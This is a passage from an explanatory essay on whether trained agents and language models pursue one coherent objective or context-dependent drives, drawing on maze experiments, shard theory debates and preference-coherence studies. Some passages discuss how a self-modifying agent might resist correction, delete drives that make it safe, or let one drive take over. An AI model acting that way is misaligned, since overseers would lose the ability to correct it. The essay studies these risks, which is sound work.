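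Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. But an agent with one fixed objective can also switch targets when distances change. Suppose cheese is worth 10 and the corner 6, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. A corner 10 steps away is then worth 2.09. If the cheese is 5 steps away, it is worth 5.90 and the agent goes for it. If the cheese is 16 steps away, it is worth 1.85 and the agent goes to the corner instead. The agent values cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, before discounting, in both cases.

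The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain by discounting delay. Cheese on the other side of a wall can look close but take many steps to reach, and an agent that only discounts delay should care about the steps. The researchers found that straight-line distance helped to predict the network's choice even when they accounted for the number of steps. They described the network's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated", meaning that cheese attracts the network more strongly when it is closer in the image. This would be a cue-dependent weight, because looking close doesn't make the cheese quicker to reach.

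The evidence for this is modest. Straight-line distance and distance in steps are closely correlated, and leaving out straight-line distance only lowered the formula's accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, more steps always made the network less likely to go for the cheese. Greater straight-line distance had this effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The network might also use straight-line distance as a rough estimate of the route's length. In that case, the estimate would be wrong, but the network's weight on cheese would not be changing.

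Mini and colleagues also inspected the network's activity about halfway through, where it consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They found 11 channels that tracked the location of the cheese. To test this, they ran the network on one maze but replaced these channels' numbers with those from another maze. The network's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affected the network mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

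When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers at this layer to a large positive value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that the network had other cheese-tracking circuits.

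In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. This made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to head there, and doing both at once could produce both effects. This suggests that the network's tendencies to head for the cheese and for the corner are at least partly separate, as shard theory would predict.

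But the experiment didn't find a way to both strengthen and weaken each drive. Adding the cheese difference didn't change how often the network went to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner. Subtracting the cheese difference also often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have removed the network's information about where the cheese was without changing its tendency to go to cheese it could see.

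### Training on one goal after another

Developers often train AI systems in several stages with different objectives, so it matters what happens to the goals learned in earlier stages. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in 8 × 8 mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each training maze contained a goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent had up to 200 moves to reach the object. It earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't.

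They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which gave them 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million moves. For the test, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. The 24 test objects, some with a new colour or shape, made 276 pairs, and each agent faced each pair 100 times.

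These 108 agents had only seen one object at a time, so nothing had rewarded them for choosing consistently between two. To test whether their choices were consistent anyway, Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent with the Elo system from chess. If A scores 200 more than B, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 more than C, the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. Such scores can't describe an agent that usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

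When fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The main text presents this as a result about the 108 agents, but an appendix gives the same figure for nearly 300, including others trained with a second object in the maze. Some of the wrong predictions may be due to chance. Over 100 trials, an agent with no preference between two objects would still have about a one-in-three chance of choosing one at least 10 percentage points more often than the other.

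The scores showed how one stage of training affected the next.

The agents kept values they had learned early in training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held across the agents trained in two stages.

Features shared by both goals became stronger and inhibited the learning of new features. When an agent that had learned to pursue one red object was then trained on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Some of these agents hardly got worse when the goal changed, because they already pursued objects with a feature of the new goal.

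The order of training could also matter if the two goals shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less when crosses were part of the second goal rather than the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no shared feature.

### A model of how the values form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's choices from its training history, without using information from inside the network.

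1. Each object has a colour and a shape. The model gives every colour and shape a value, and an object's value, v, is the sum of the two.
2. The feature values come from ten hidden numbers, called latent variables, through a fixed table, S. The table controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how far learning about one feature affects the others.
3. The values determine the agent's choices. With one object in the maze, the chance of reaching it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With objects a and b, the chance of reaching a first is e^(vₐ)/(e^(vₐ) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 represents reaching neither.
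4. For each stage of training, the model changes the latent variables in 100 small steps. Each step increases the chance of reaching the goal, plus a bonus for staying somewhat unpredictable, whose size is set by a number called τ. The next stage starts from wherever the last one ended.
5. The researchers compare the predictions with the agents' real choices, then adjust S, τ and the starting value to improve the fit. In all, they fit 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent.

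The bonus keeps the values from growing forever. With only the goal in the maze, the goal's value stops changing at 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so the limit is about 1.4, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

For a simple example, suppose the agent learns every feature equally fast, all values start at zero, and the limit is 1.4.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
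| Red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Training on the red cross divides the 1.4 equally between "red" and "cross". When training on the red diamond begins, "red" already gives the diamond a value of 0.7, so "red" and "diamond" each get half of the remaining 0.7. "Cross" keeps its value because nothing in the second stage acts on it. "Red" becomes stronger, and "diamond" ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Reversing the order swaps the values of "cross" and "diamond".

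In the fitted model, the agent learns some features much faster than others. Training on a red cross raises the value of "cross" about twice as much as the value of "red". Training on a black cross raises "cross" nearly seven times as much as "black", perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

In 87.71% of cases, again leaving out near ties, the model correctly predicted which of the two objects an agent would choose more often. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when the researchers ignored trials in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last goal was right 77.28% of the time by the first measure, so earlier training matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right 87.10% of the time, almost as often as the full model. Order has an effect in some cases, but it explains little of the overall variation.

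The researchers also trained agents with a distractor in the maze, a second object that earned no reward. With this setup, old and new values could conflict during training. Suppose the agent has trained on a red cross and then a red diamond, and now trains on a red diamond with a blue cross as the distractor. The agent sometimes goes to the blue cross, so training lowers the values of "blue" and "cross" while raising those of "red" and "diamond". How much the values fall depends on how likely the agent is to choose the distractor.

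Even then, the old value doesn't disappear. In the simplified model, training stops changing the values once the agent reaches the goal about 80% of the time. By that point "cross" has fallen from 0.70 to about 0.45, and the agent no longer chooses the distractor often enough for training to reduce that value further.

### One ranking from several values

An agent can have one ranking of objects even if training never merges its values. In the example, after training on the red cross and then the red diamond, the agent values "red" at 1.05, "cross" at 0.70 and "diamond" at 0.35. If it values "blue" at zero, it ranks the objects as follows.

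| Object | Value |
|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.75 |
| Red diamond | 1.40 |
| Blue cross | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond | 0.35 |

The agent ranks these objects by a weighted sum with fixed weights, so it has an effective objective over them. This objective differs from what either stage of training rewarded. The agent ranks the red cross above the red diamond even though its latest training rewarded only the red diamond.

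For real agents, an object's value wasn't exactly the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When Brown and Young instead gave every object its own value for each agent, the average prediction error fell from 0.125 to 0.092, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A model with more numbers to adjust should fit better anyway, so the drop doesn't show how much combinations of colour and shape matter.

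The test also provides little evidence about cue-dependent weights, because it averages over many mazes. Suppose an agent prefers a red cross to a blue ring 90% of the time when it starts beside a wall, but only 30% of the time when it starts in the open. If half the test mazes start it beside a wall and half in the open, it chooses the red cross 60% of the time overall. A score gap of about 70 points matches that 60%, but doesn't show that the agent usually prefers the blue ring when it starts in the open.

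Many such reversals could therefore go unnoticed even if one score per object fits the averages well. The test mazes also all came from the same generator and had nothing like the lamps or radio that changed the earlier agents' behaviour. A better test would compare an agent's choices in mazes that differ only in some irrelevant signal. The cheese experiment came closer to this because it looked at how choices varied from maze to maze, although distance is rarely irrelevant.

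### Why training might favour a simpler value

The maze experiments show that separate values can survive training, but the networks were small and had simple goals. In *Value systematization* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process that might merge values in more capable systems. Value systematization is his term for relearning old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones.

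Suppose the robot has separate drives to put toys in the box, shoes on the rack and cups in the cupboard. It might come to represent all three as cases of a broader value, "everything in its place". If that value leads to the same action as the separate drives in every training situation, the robot gets the same reward either way. So reward alone can't explain why the robot would adopt the broader value.

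Ngo thinks the explanation is a preference for simplicity, as when scientists replace several theories with one that covers them all. One broad value may be simpler to represent than a long list, and it can apply to things the list leaves out, such as an umbrella. But it might lead the robot to clear away a jigsaw puzzle that a child is still working on. He uses "conservatism" for the opposing tendency to preserve existing values and goals. His clearest human example of systematization is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare. Utilitarians have to reject some of the intuitions they started with, and he thinks few people care enough about simplicity to do that.

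He suggests several ways training could favour simplicity. Networks trained by gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments, tend to find simple solutions. Developers often strengthen this tendency with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights. In grokking, a network that already fits its training data suddenly gets much better at new cases after further training. The usual explanation is that it has found a simpler rule that generalises. A developer might also reward a system for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, which could favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

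Gradient descent could also help preserve a network's existing values. Each adjustment is small, so these values will normally change slowly. Earlier layers can be harder to change than later ones, so values stored there may last longer. Developers may also prefer systems whose values don't shift suddenly, because those systems behave more reliably.

Training could narrow a value as well as broaden it. Ngo calls the narrowing "value concretization". Suppose a system values acquiring resources, and its developers then train it in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns as much reward there as valuing resources in general. If "money" is simpler to represent, the system may eventually lose the broader value.

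Merging and discarding can work together. If a system merges nine of its ten values into one, the tenth becomes a large part of what the system still has to represent. Training might then simplify the system further by discarding the tenth value. The system would end up with a single objective that never included that value.

Ngo is sympathetic to shard theory but thinks its proponents overlook this kind of change. A person might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, and then lie whenever lying seems useful. The drive to be honest would have lost its independent influence, even though it helped shape the person's new view.

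He also doubts that systematization would go as far as some people fear, as in the well-known scenario where an AI system ends up wanting to fill the world with some tiny molecular pattern. To end up with that goal, the system would have to move through goals that its earlier values opposed, and he expects early advanced systems to be at least as conservative as people. Their networks can be much larger than human brains and learn from more data, so they may have less need for simplicity.

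The simplest value might be about something other than molecules, because a capable system will have concepts at many scales, including power, intelligence and human flourishing. A value based on any of these could be simple for the system to represent and still be much closer to what it valued before. He adds that a simple value may require complicated strategies, so it is unclear how much simpler the whole system would become.

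### What the maze results test

The maze results fit the conservative side of this account. In Brown and Young's model, training to convergence on a single goal makes the smallest change to the latent variables that gives the goal its required value. Early values persist because whatever doesn't need to change stays the same. The model correctly predicted most of the agents' choices.

There is less evidence for systematization, in which narrower goals become special cases of a broader one. An agent that trains on a red cross and then a red diamond comes to value "red" more strongly, and "red things" covers both goals. But if the agent valued crosses only as red things, it should no longer care about a cross that isn't red. Instead, features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their influence, even when the two goals shared another feature, so the broader value grew stronger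 but did not absorb the old one.

Agents trained on a wider range of features also pursued more kinds of objects. Under the model, an agent that values more features will find something it values in more objects. This is a simpler explanation than the beginning of a general desire to reach objects.

The results also count against rapid concretization, since training on a new goal for 3 million moves didn't remove the values that the agents no longer needed. But Brown and Young don't list weight decay, one of the main pressures towards simplicity, among their training settings. They also note that much longer training might make earlier values less important, as research on grokking suggests. Their experiments used one kind of network and one training algorithm, with only one run for each sequence of goals.

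None of these experiments tests whether a system with a rich understanding of the world would reorganise its values around a broader concept. The maze agents choose between shapes and colours, while Ngo is concerned with concepts such as obedience, morality and power. He says his account is very speculative. One commenter on his post objected that people systematize their values mostly through explicit moral reasoning, and that this tells us little about what gradient descent does to a network. The objection applies to the human examples, but not to the evidence that networks tend towards simple solutions. That evidence mostly concerns how networks learn to make predictions, and may not extend to the goals they pursue.

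Tim Hua's post *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* proposes looking for this process in language models. He thinks these models are starting to have preferences that resemble values and affect their decisions, so it is now possible to start developing measurements. He doesn't consider changes of this kind a real problem in current models, and the post contains no results.

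Researchers could also test this more directly by training an agent in mazes on a red cross, a red diamond and a red ring, and continuing long after its reward stops improving, with and without weight decay. If the agent gradually stopped pursuing blue crosses but pursued red objects of every shape, training would have replaced several values with a broader one. If it kept pursuing blue crosses, the separate values would have persisted despite the pressure towards simplicity.

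## Would an agent that reflects on its drives merge them?

The maze agents could not examine or change their own values. A more capable agent might notice that seeing a guest keeps distracting it from its work, and decide to do something about it.

An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its way of making decisions after reflecting on it. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to single properties. A property is reflectively stable if an AI system would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. For example, a robot might choose to keep its drive to tidy but not its fear of stairs, in which case only the drive to tidy would be reflectively stable.

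People who expect reflection to merge an agent's drives usually imagine that the agent builds a model of itself, including what activates each drive, and uses it to predict what will happen when drives conflict. In this picture, if the agent dislikes the predicted outcome, it can adopt a new rule, avoid the trigger, rewrite part of itself or build a successor without the conflict. People do a mild version of this when they stop buying crisps because they know they can't resist them.

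Agents might start to reflect as a side effect of getting better at long tasks. Suppose the robot sets out to feed a guest, decides to make pasta, and looks for a saucepan. If it can't find one, it should reconsider the pasta. Lucassen and colleagues propose a general criterion for when to reconsider. The agent checks whether planning again from any step in its plan, from finding the saucepan up to feeding the guest, would change what it does next, given everything it now knows. An agent that applied this criterion all the way up would also reconsider its highest goals. If it would reject any of those goals on examination, better planning would eventually lead it to drop them.

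### Two arguments for convergence

In *Review of AI Alignment Progress* (2023), the blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that he felt less confused once he gave up utility functions and thought of values as embedded in heuristics or subagents. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that utility functions are the only reflectively stable carriers of value we know of.

Suppose the robot cares only about clear floors and could rewrite itself to care only about full batteries. It would refuse, because it would judge the rewrite by its current goal, and the rewrite would lead to fewer clear floors. For the same reason, it would give its own goal to any robot it built. Dai worried that nobody has a similar argument for agents with other kinds of values, so we don't know what they will want in the long run.

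His claim was about what we know, so it doesn't rule out other stable arrangements. The argument also has exceptions. If a second robot offered to clear many more floors provided the first came to care a little about batteries, the first might get more clear floors by accepting. Stability also isn't always welcome to the people in charge, because an agent that protects its objective may resist their attempts to correct it.

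Others in the discussion doubted that an agent should want its values to stay fixed. One participant wanted his own values to become more stable over time but didn't mind if they changed moderately in the meantime. An agent with this attitude could be reflectively stable in how it revises its values, even if the values kept changing.

Dai also asked shard theorists whether a bundle of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximiser, either through a compromise among the shards or because some came to dominate. Alex Turner, one of the theory's founders, replied that he expected this of a wide range of such minds. He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs when it should be working, it does worse in life and ends up with fewer diamonds and fewer dogs. A way of deciding that avoids the daydreams would therefore serve both drives.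 Given enough time and ability to change itself, the agent would remove such conflicts.

Turner considered this a fairly mild claim because he thinks of utility as a measure that the agent makes for its own use. If the agent could foresee that maximising some function would fill the universe with tiny things that barely count as dogs or diamonds, its drives would weigh against adopting that function, and it would look for one whose results seemed normal by its present standards.

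Dai agreed, but asked what would happen if the shards chose badly, or if competition forced the agent to become more of an optimiser before it was ready. Turner's safeguard covers only the consequences the agent foresees. A function might give sensible answers in every case the agent considered and bizarre ones in other cases. By the time those cases arise, the agent may have replaced the drives that would have opposed the bizarre answers.

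Dai and Turner also differed over how far the process would go. Dai suggested that one explicit function for all situations would be the surest way to prevent future conflicts and would make it easier to merge with similar agents. Turner thought an agent wouldn't use much computation on strange situations it didn't expect to meet. Both expected a good deal of convergence and disagreed mostly about how much this reveals about what the agent will do.

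### A test with preference cycles

If Turner is right, an agent that finds a conflict in its own preferences should often want to remove it. Lucassen and colleagues tested something close to this on two older OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck by acquiring cards.

The researchers described a state of the game, drew six cards at random and asked the model which card it preferred in each pair. They then searched its answers for circular preferences. For each cycle, they asked the model whether it would change its preferences to remove the cycle. They used 50 sets of cards and six wordings of this second question, three about keeping the cycle and three about removing it.

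GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also always chose to remove its cycles under all six wordings, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Ignorance of the cards probably doesn't explain the cycles. The researchers tested both models 100 times on each of four pairs in which one card is strictly better. GPT-4 always chose the better card, and GPT-3.5-turbo made mistakes on only one pair, where it was right 89 times.

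This is weak evidence about merging drives. Cards in Dominion matter only as means to winning, so a cycle is probably a mistake by a standard the model already has. Correcting such a mistake is easier than settling a conflict between two things one values for their own sake. The models also only said what they would do, and didn't change anything about themselves.

A second experiment examined when the models abandon a failing plan. The researchers asked the models to solve quadratic equations by trying factoring first, although factoring would not work on any of them. They interrupted the models' reasoning at intervals to ask whether it was time to switch methods. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it actually switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. In a third experiment, the models repeatedly chose among three options with different average payouts, and their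 ability to settle on the best one showed no obvious trend with scale.

Lucassen and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more likely both to re-examine their goals and to abandon unstable ones. They call the results very preliminary, and two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. They say GPT-4's smaller number of cycles might mean that it is approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct it, or that it is on the way to resisting correction.

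The question about cycles also didn't cover what the model would replace them with. Which card ranks first depends on which preference the model reverses, as with p, q and r.

### Who is active when the agent reflects

The agent with the lamps has the same choice of replacements. Suppose it starts with (4, 4) again, but this time knows both trades are coming and can commit in advance to accepting or refusing each one.

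| Commitment | Final holdings (x, y) | Value under A: 3x + y | Value under B: x + 3y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | (3, 3) | 12 | 12 |
| Refuse both | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Accept only the trade under A | (5, 2) | 17 | 11 |
| Accept only the trade under B | (2, 5) | 11 | 17 |

Under either lamp, the agent would rather refuse both trades than accept both, as Turner's argument predicts. But its first choice is to accept only the trade offered under the lamp that is lit when it chooses. If it commits itself while lamp A is lit, it will therefore act like an agent that always values its holdings at 3x + y, and if it commits itself while lamp B is lit, it will act like one that always values them at x + 3y. Refusing both trades would be a compromise, and would fit an agent that always uses x + y.

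Some drives may hardly ever be active while an agent is planning. One commenter on shard theory argued that reflection would therefore produce an objective dominated by the one or few drives most closely tied to reflective thought, perhaps a drive to do science or to gain power, rather than a weighted sum of all the drives. Many people feel an urge to eat ice cream when they see it, but few think eating it is valuable in itself. The commenter expected an agent to regard its remaining drives in the same way, as quirks to plan around. If the drives that make an AI system safe were among them, the system would plan around those too.

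Suppose the household robot plans each day the night before, alone in a room with toys in view, so its tidying drive is active. Its drive to please responds only to people it can see, so it has no weight at night, even though the robot knows a guest is coming. The robot considers four policies for the next day. The last two columns use weights of 1 for tidying and 0 for pleasing at night, and 1 for tidying and 1.5 for pleasing when both the toys and the guest are in view.

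| Policy | Tidying score | Pleasing score | Total at night | Total with guest in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now, stopping at every request | 4 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| See to requests once an hour | 7 | 7 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Tidy behind a closed door | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait on the guest all day | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

At night the robot decides to tidy behind a closed door. With the guest and the toys in view, it would decide to handle requests once an hour. With the guest there but the toys out of sight, only the drive to please would affect its decision, and it would wait on the guest all day.

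The first row shows what happens without a bargain between the drives. The hourly policy is the only alternative that improves both scores, so a bargain would lead to that policy. But this bargain doesn't determine a complete objective, because the hourly policy is best under any fixed weights that make pleasing between about 0.43 and 2.33 times as important as tidying. If the tidying drive took over instead, the agent would have a more definite objective, which is a clear floor, and the guest would be an obstacle to it.

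One reason the robot might choose the bargain at night, when only the tidying drive has any weight, is that the drive to please can disrupt its plan later. Suppose the robot closes the door but can't lock itself in. When the guest looks in, the drive to please activates, and the robot abandons its plan and spends most of the day on requests. If this leaves it with a tidying score of 2, the hourly policy is better even by the standard of tidying alone. The robot would also keep to that policy the next day as long as the toys stayed in view, because the policy would then have the highest total.

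If the robot could rewrite itself overnight and delete its drive to please, this reason would disappear, because it could then tidy all day and score 10. So the ability to modify itself, which Turner's argument relies on to remove conflicts, also makes a takeover easier. A drive that is absent from planning has much more influence over an agent that can't rewrite itself than over one that can.

Imagination might protect such a drive. People who picture a scene vividly often feel some of what they would feel in it, and a planner that simulates the next day in detail might likewise activate drives that respond to what it simulates. In the example, the hourly policy beats the closed door once the drive to please has a weight above 3/7 (about 0.43), which is less than a third of its weight when the guest is there. So a takeover is most likely when the agent plans abstractly, or when imagined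 cues have little effect on its drives.

If the robot can revise its policy at any time but can't make a revision permanent, it may never settle. Each night it would decide on the closed door, and each day, on seeing the guest, it would go back to hourly visits. It would reach both decisions by reflecting on how it ought to behave. The first revision it couldn't undo would then determine its final objective, so the outcome would depend on when it became able to make one.

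Some drives may include no preferences to bargain over. AI Impacts point out that pressure towards coherence applies only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. A reflex to grab any toy within reach needn't include a preference for more toys in boxes. To make the reflex part of an overall objective, the agent has to interpret it, and more than one interpretation may fit. Someone who panics at the sight of spiders could treat the panic as a nuisance to get rid of, or conclude that they dislike spiders and would prefer a world with fewer of them. Value systematization could influence this choice, because an agent that likes simple values may choose the interpretation that fits best with its other values.

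### Could the drives keep their contexts?

In *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod doubts that reflection leads to one utility function at all. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximise the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". DragonGod argues that no such function would describe a bundle of shards, even after unlimited reflection or enhancement, because shards have different weights in different contexts.

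*What are we assuming about utility functions?* sets out the opposite hypothesis for people, that each person's values would converge to some utility function if they had suitable time and resources to reflect. Even if this is true, the function they reach could depend on the circumstances in which they reflect. The lamp agent, for example, would converge whenever it made its commitment, but to a different function under each lamp.

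The restriction to functions over states matters because everything maximises some function of its whole history, as DragonGod accepts in *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?*. The dispute is therefore about whether a reflective agent would maximise a function that is fixed and reasonably simple.

DragonGod moves too quickly from how the drives work now to how they would work after reflection. The lamp agent's weights now depend on context, but the agent would commit itself to acting as if they were fixed. DragonGod also appeals to evidence from people and animals, and suggests in *Contra Strong Coherence* that perfect maximisation of a simple function is "anti-natural". One critic replied that people and animals can't rewrite themselves, so they are weak evidence about minds that can. DragonGod thought this reply assumed what it was meant to prove. The reply does weaken the evidence from animals,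 but it gives no reason to expect convergence.

Another critic asked whether DragonGod would take a pill that increased coherence. DragonGod would refuse it, and would also refuse one that reduced coherence, but would take pills that changed particular values, such as an urge that interfered with more important ones. The critic pointed out that changing such an urge would itself make DragonGod more coherent, and asked where a long series of such changes would lead. An agent could become much more coherent this way without caring about coherence. But it would stop once no further change seemed worthwhile, and some context-dependent weights might remain.

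For example, suppose the robot has drives for cleanliness and quiet, with weights of 3 and 1 in the garage and 1 and 3 in the nursery. Running its vacuum cleaner more gently in the garage would lose one unit of cleanliness and gain two of quiet. Running it harder in the nursery would lose one unit of quiet and gain two of cleanliness. The robot currently rejects both changes, because each lowers the weighted total for that room by 1.

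If the drives concern only total cleanliness and total quiet in the house, making the two changes together serves both drives, since each total rises by one unit. A robot that reflected on this would have a reason to stop using different weights in different rooms. But suppose quiet matters three times as much in the nursery, where the baby sleeps, and cleanliness matters three times as much in the garage, where people step in oil and track it through the house. For the quiet drive, the changes are then worth +2 in the garage and −3 in the nursery. For the cleanliness drive, they are worth −3 in the garage and +2 in the nursery. Each drive has a net loss of 1, so neither gives the robot a reason to make the two changes.

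In the second case the drives endorse their own contexts, and the robot also has an effective objective. It maximises a fixed sum in which garage cleanliness and nursery quiet count three times as much as garage quiet and nursery cleanliness. This sum fits the robot's choices because it distinguishes the two rooms, and it is simple enough to use for predicting what the robot will do. DragonGod would still be right that no function of total cleanliness and total quiet fits those choices. Drives can also endorse a cue because it carries information, as the colour of the cake did for Alice and Bob.

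An agent can even be reflectively stable without maximising the expected value of any function over outcomes. The earlier robot multiplied its drives' scores, as in Nash bargaining, and preferred a coin toss to either tidying or charging outright. If the coin lands on tidying and the robot applies its rule again, another toss scores 20 and tidying scores 0, so it keeps tossing and never does either job.

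A robot that foresaw this would change its rule. It could choose the best plan at the start and then carry it out, which here means tossing the coin once and acting on the result. This plan has a product of 20, and the robot has no reason to abandon the new rule. But it still prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes, which violates the independence axiom.

In the discussion of McCluskey's post, one participant said that reflective stability had led him to reject utility functions, for a similar reason. He was thinking of an agent that chooses a whole policy and doesn't re-evaluate it after each new observation. Such an agent might strictly prefer a mixture of two outcomes to either one. Another participant explained that the usual arguments barely apply to this agent because it makes only one decision, the choice of policy, and so has no other decisions that could conflict with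 it.

A committee whose members can each veto a change may also be stable. Its members may first agree to changes that benefit them all, such as the contract between John and David. Once every remaining change would make some member worse off, the committee keeps its way of deciding, even if it still doesn't rank mushroom against anchovy.

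## Do today's language models choose as if they had one ranking?

Researchers test language models with a method they call forced choice. They describe two outcomes, make the model pick one, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. The model has to pick even if it doesn't rank the two outcomes. If a single ranking predicts nearly all of the picks, the model at least answers these questions as if it had one objective.

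### Fitting one scale to many answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative pairs to test. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers to find how often the model chose each outcome.

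A model's answers to the same pair can vary, so they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one occasion to the next. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Suppose two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The bottom of the fraction is √0.36 = 0.6, so the gap is one standard deviation, and the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time. Like the Elo scores of Brown and Young's maze agents, these utilities can't fit an agent whose usual preferences form a circle.

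Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gave more decisive answers, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle also fell, to below 1% for the largest models. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a 25% chance, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

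A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence against a bundle of drives than it might seem. Suppose a model had three drives, each with a random ranking of three outcomes, and chose between each pair of outcomes by majority vote. Its choices would form a cycle only about 6% of the time, and less often if the drives tended to agree. If the model instead added up the drives' scores with fixed weights, its choices would never form a cycle.

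The test's questions also all have the same form. The household robot's weights depended on its guest and its battery, but while neither changed, the robot had one consistent ranking of tidying, charging and fetching tea. A language model whose drives respond to context could look just as consistent while its context stays the same. The descriptions might activate different drives, but little else changes between questions.

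Some of the study's other results involve a change of context. The researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether it named the option with its highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, so the ranking partly carries over, but it doesn't explain many of the answers.

GPT-4o's fitted utilities also implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when someone asks it directly. If the model has a bundle of motivations, the direct question could activate a drive to treat people equally that the pairwise questions don't. Or the model may be bad at describing its own choices.

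A utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense has to cover gambles as well as sure outcomes. So the researchers also fitted utilities to gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each gamble's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, including when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with an election result.

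Their results on delayed rewards fit a single fixed objective less neatly. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to 60 months. A constant discount factor fitted its choices poorly, but a hyperbolic curve, on which each further month of waiting matters less, fitted them well. Pitis's combination of a patient and an impatient drive produced a curve of the same general shape and led the agent to put off its work day after day. But people often discount hyperbolically too, and GPT-4o may have picked up the pattern from their writing, so the resemblance doesn't show that it has two drives.

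### Making an outcome slightly better

A fitted ranking is more convincing if it still works when the options change. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection. They turned each statement into a seven-step ladder, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below and three better versions above. For a statement about a recession, the lower steps might describe a deeper recession and the higher steps a milder one.

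Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human reviewers flagged 35 for revision, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a sensible order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each, swapping the order of the options half the time. This is like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg to see whether it is now preferred to the wedding album, but with several improvements in a row.

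If a model prefers the fourth step to some comparison statement, and the fifth step to the fourth, it should also prefer the fifth step to the comparison statement. Ajayi and colleagues therefore plotted how often each step won against each comparison statement, which gave 3,000 curves per model. Their main measure was the share of curves that never fell from one step to the next. They also counted the curves that showed a statistically clear trend across the steps. They ran six of the models both with and without letting them reason through the question before answering.

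| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

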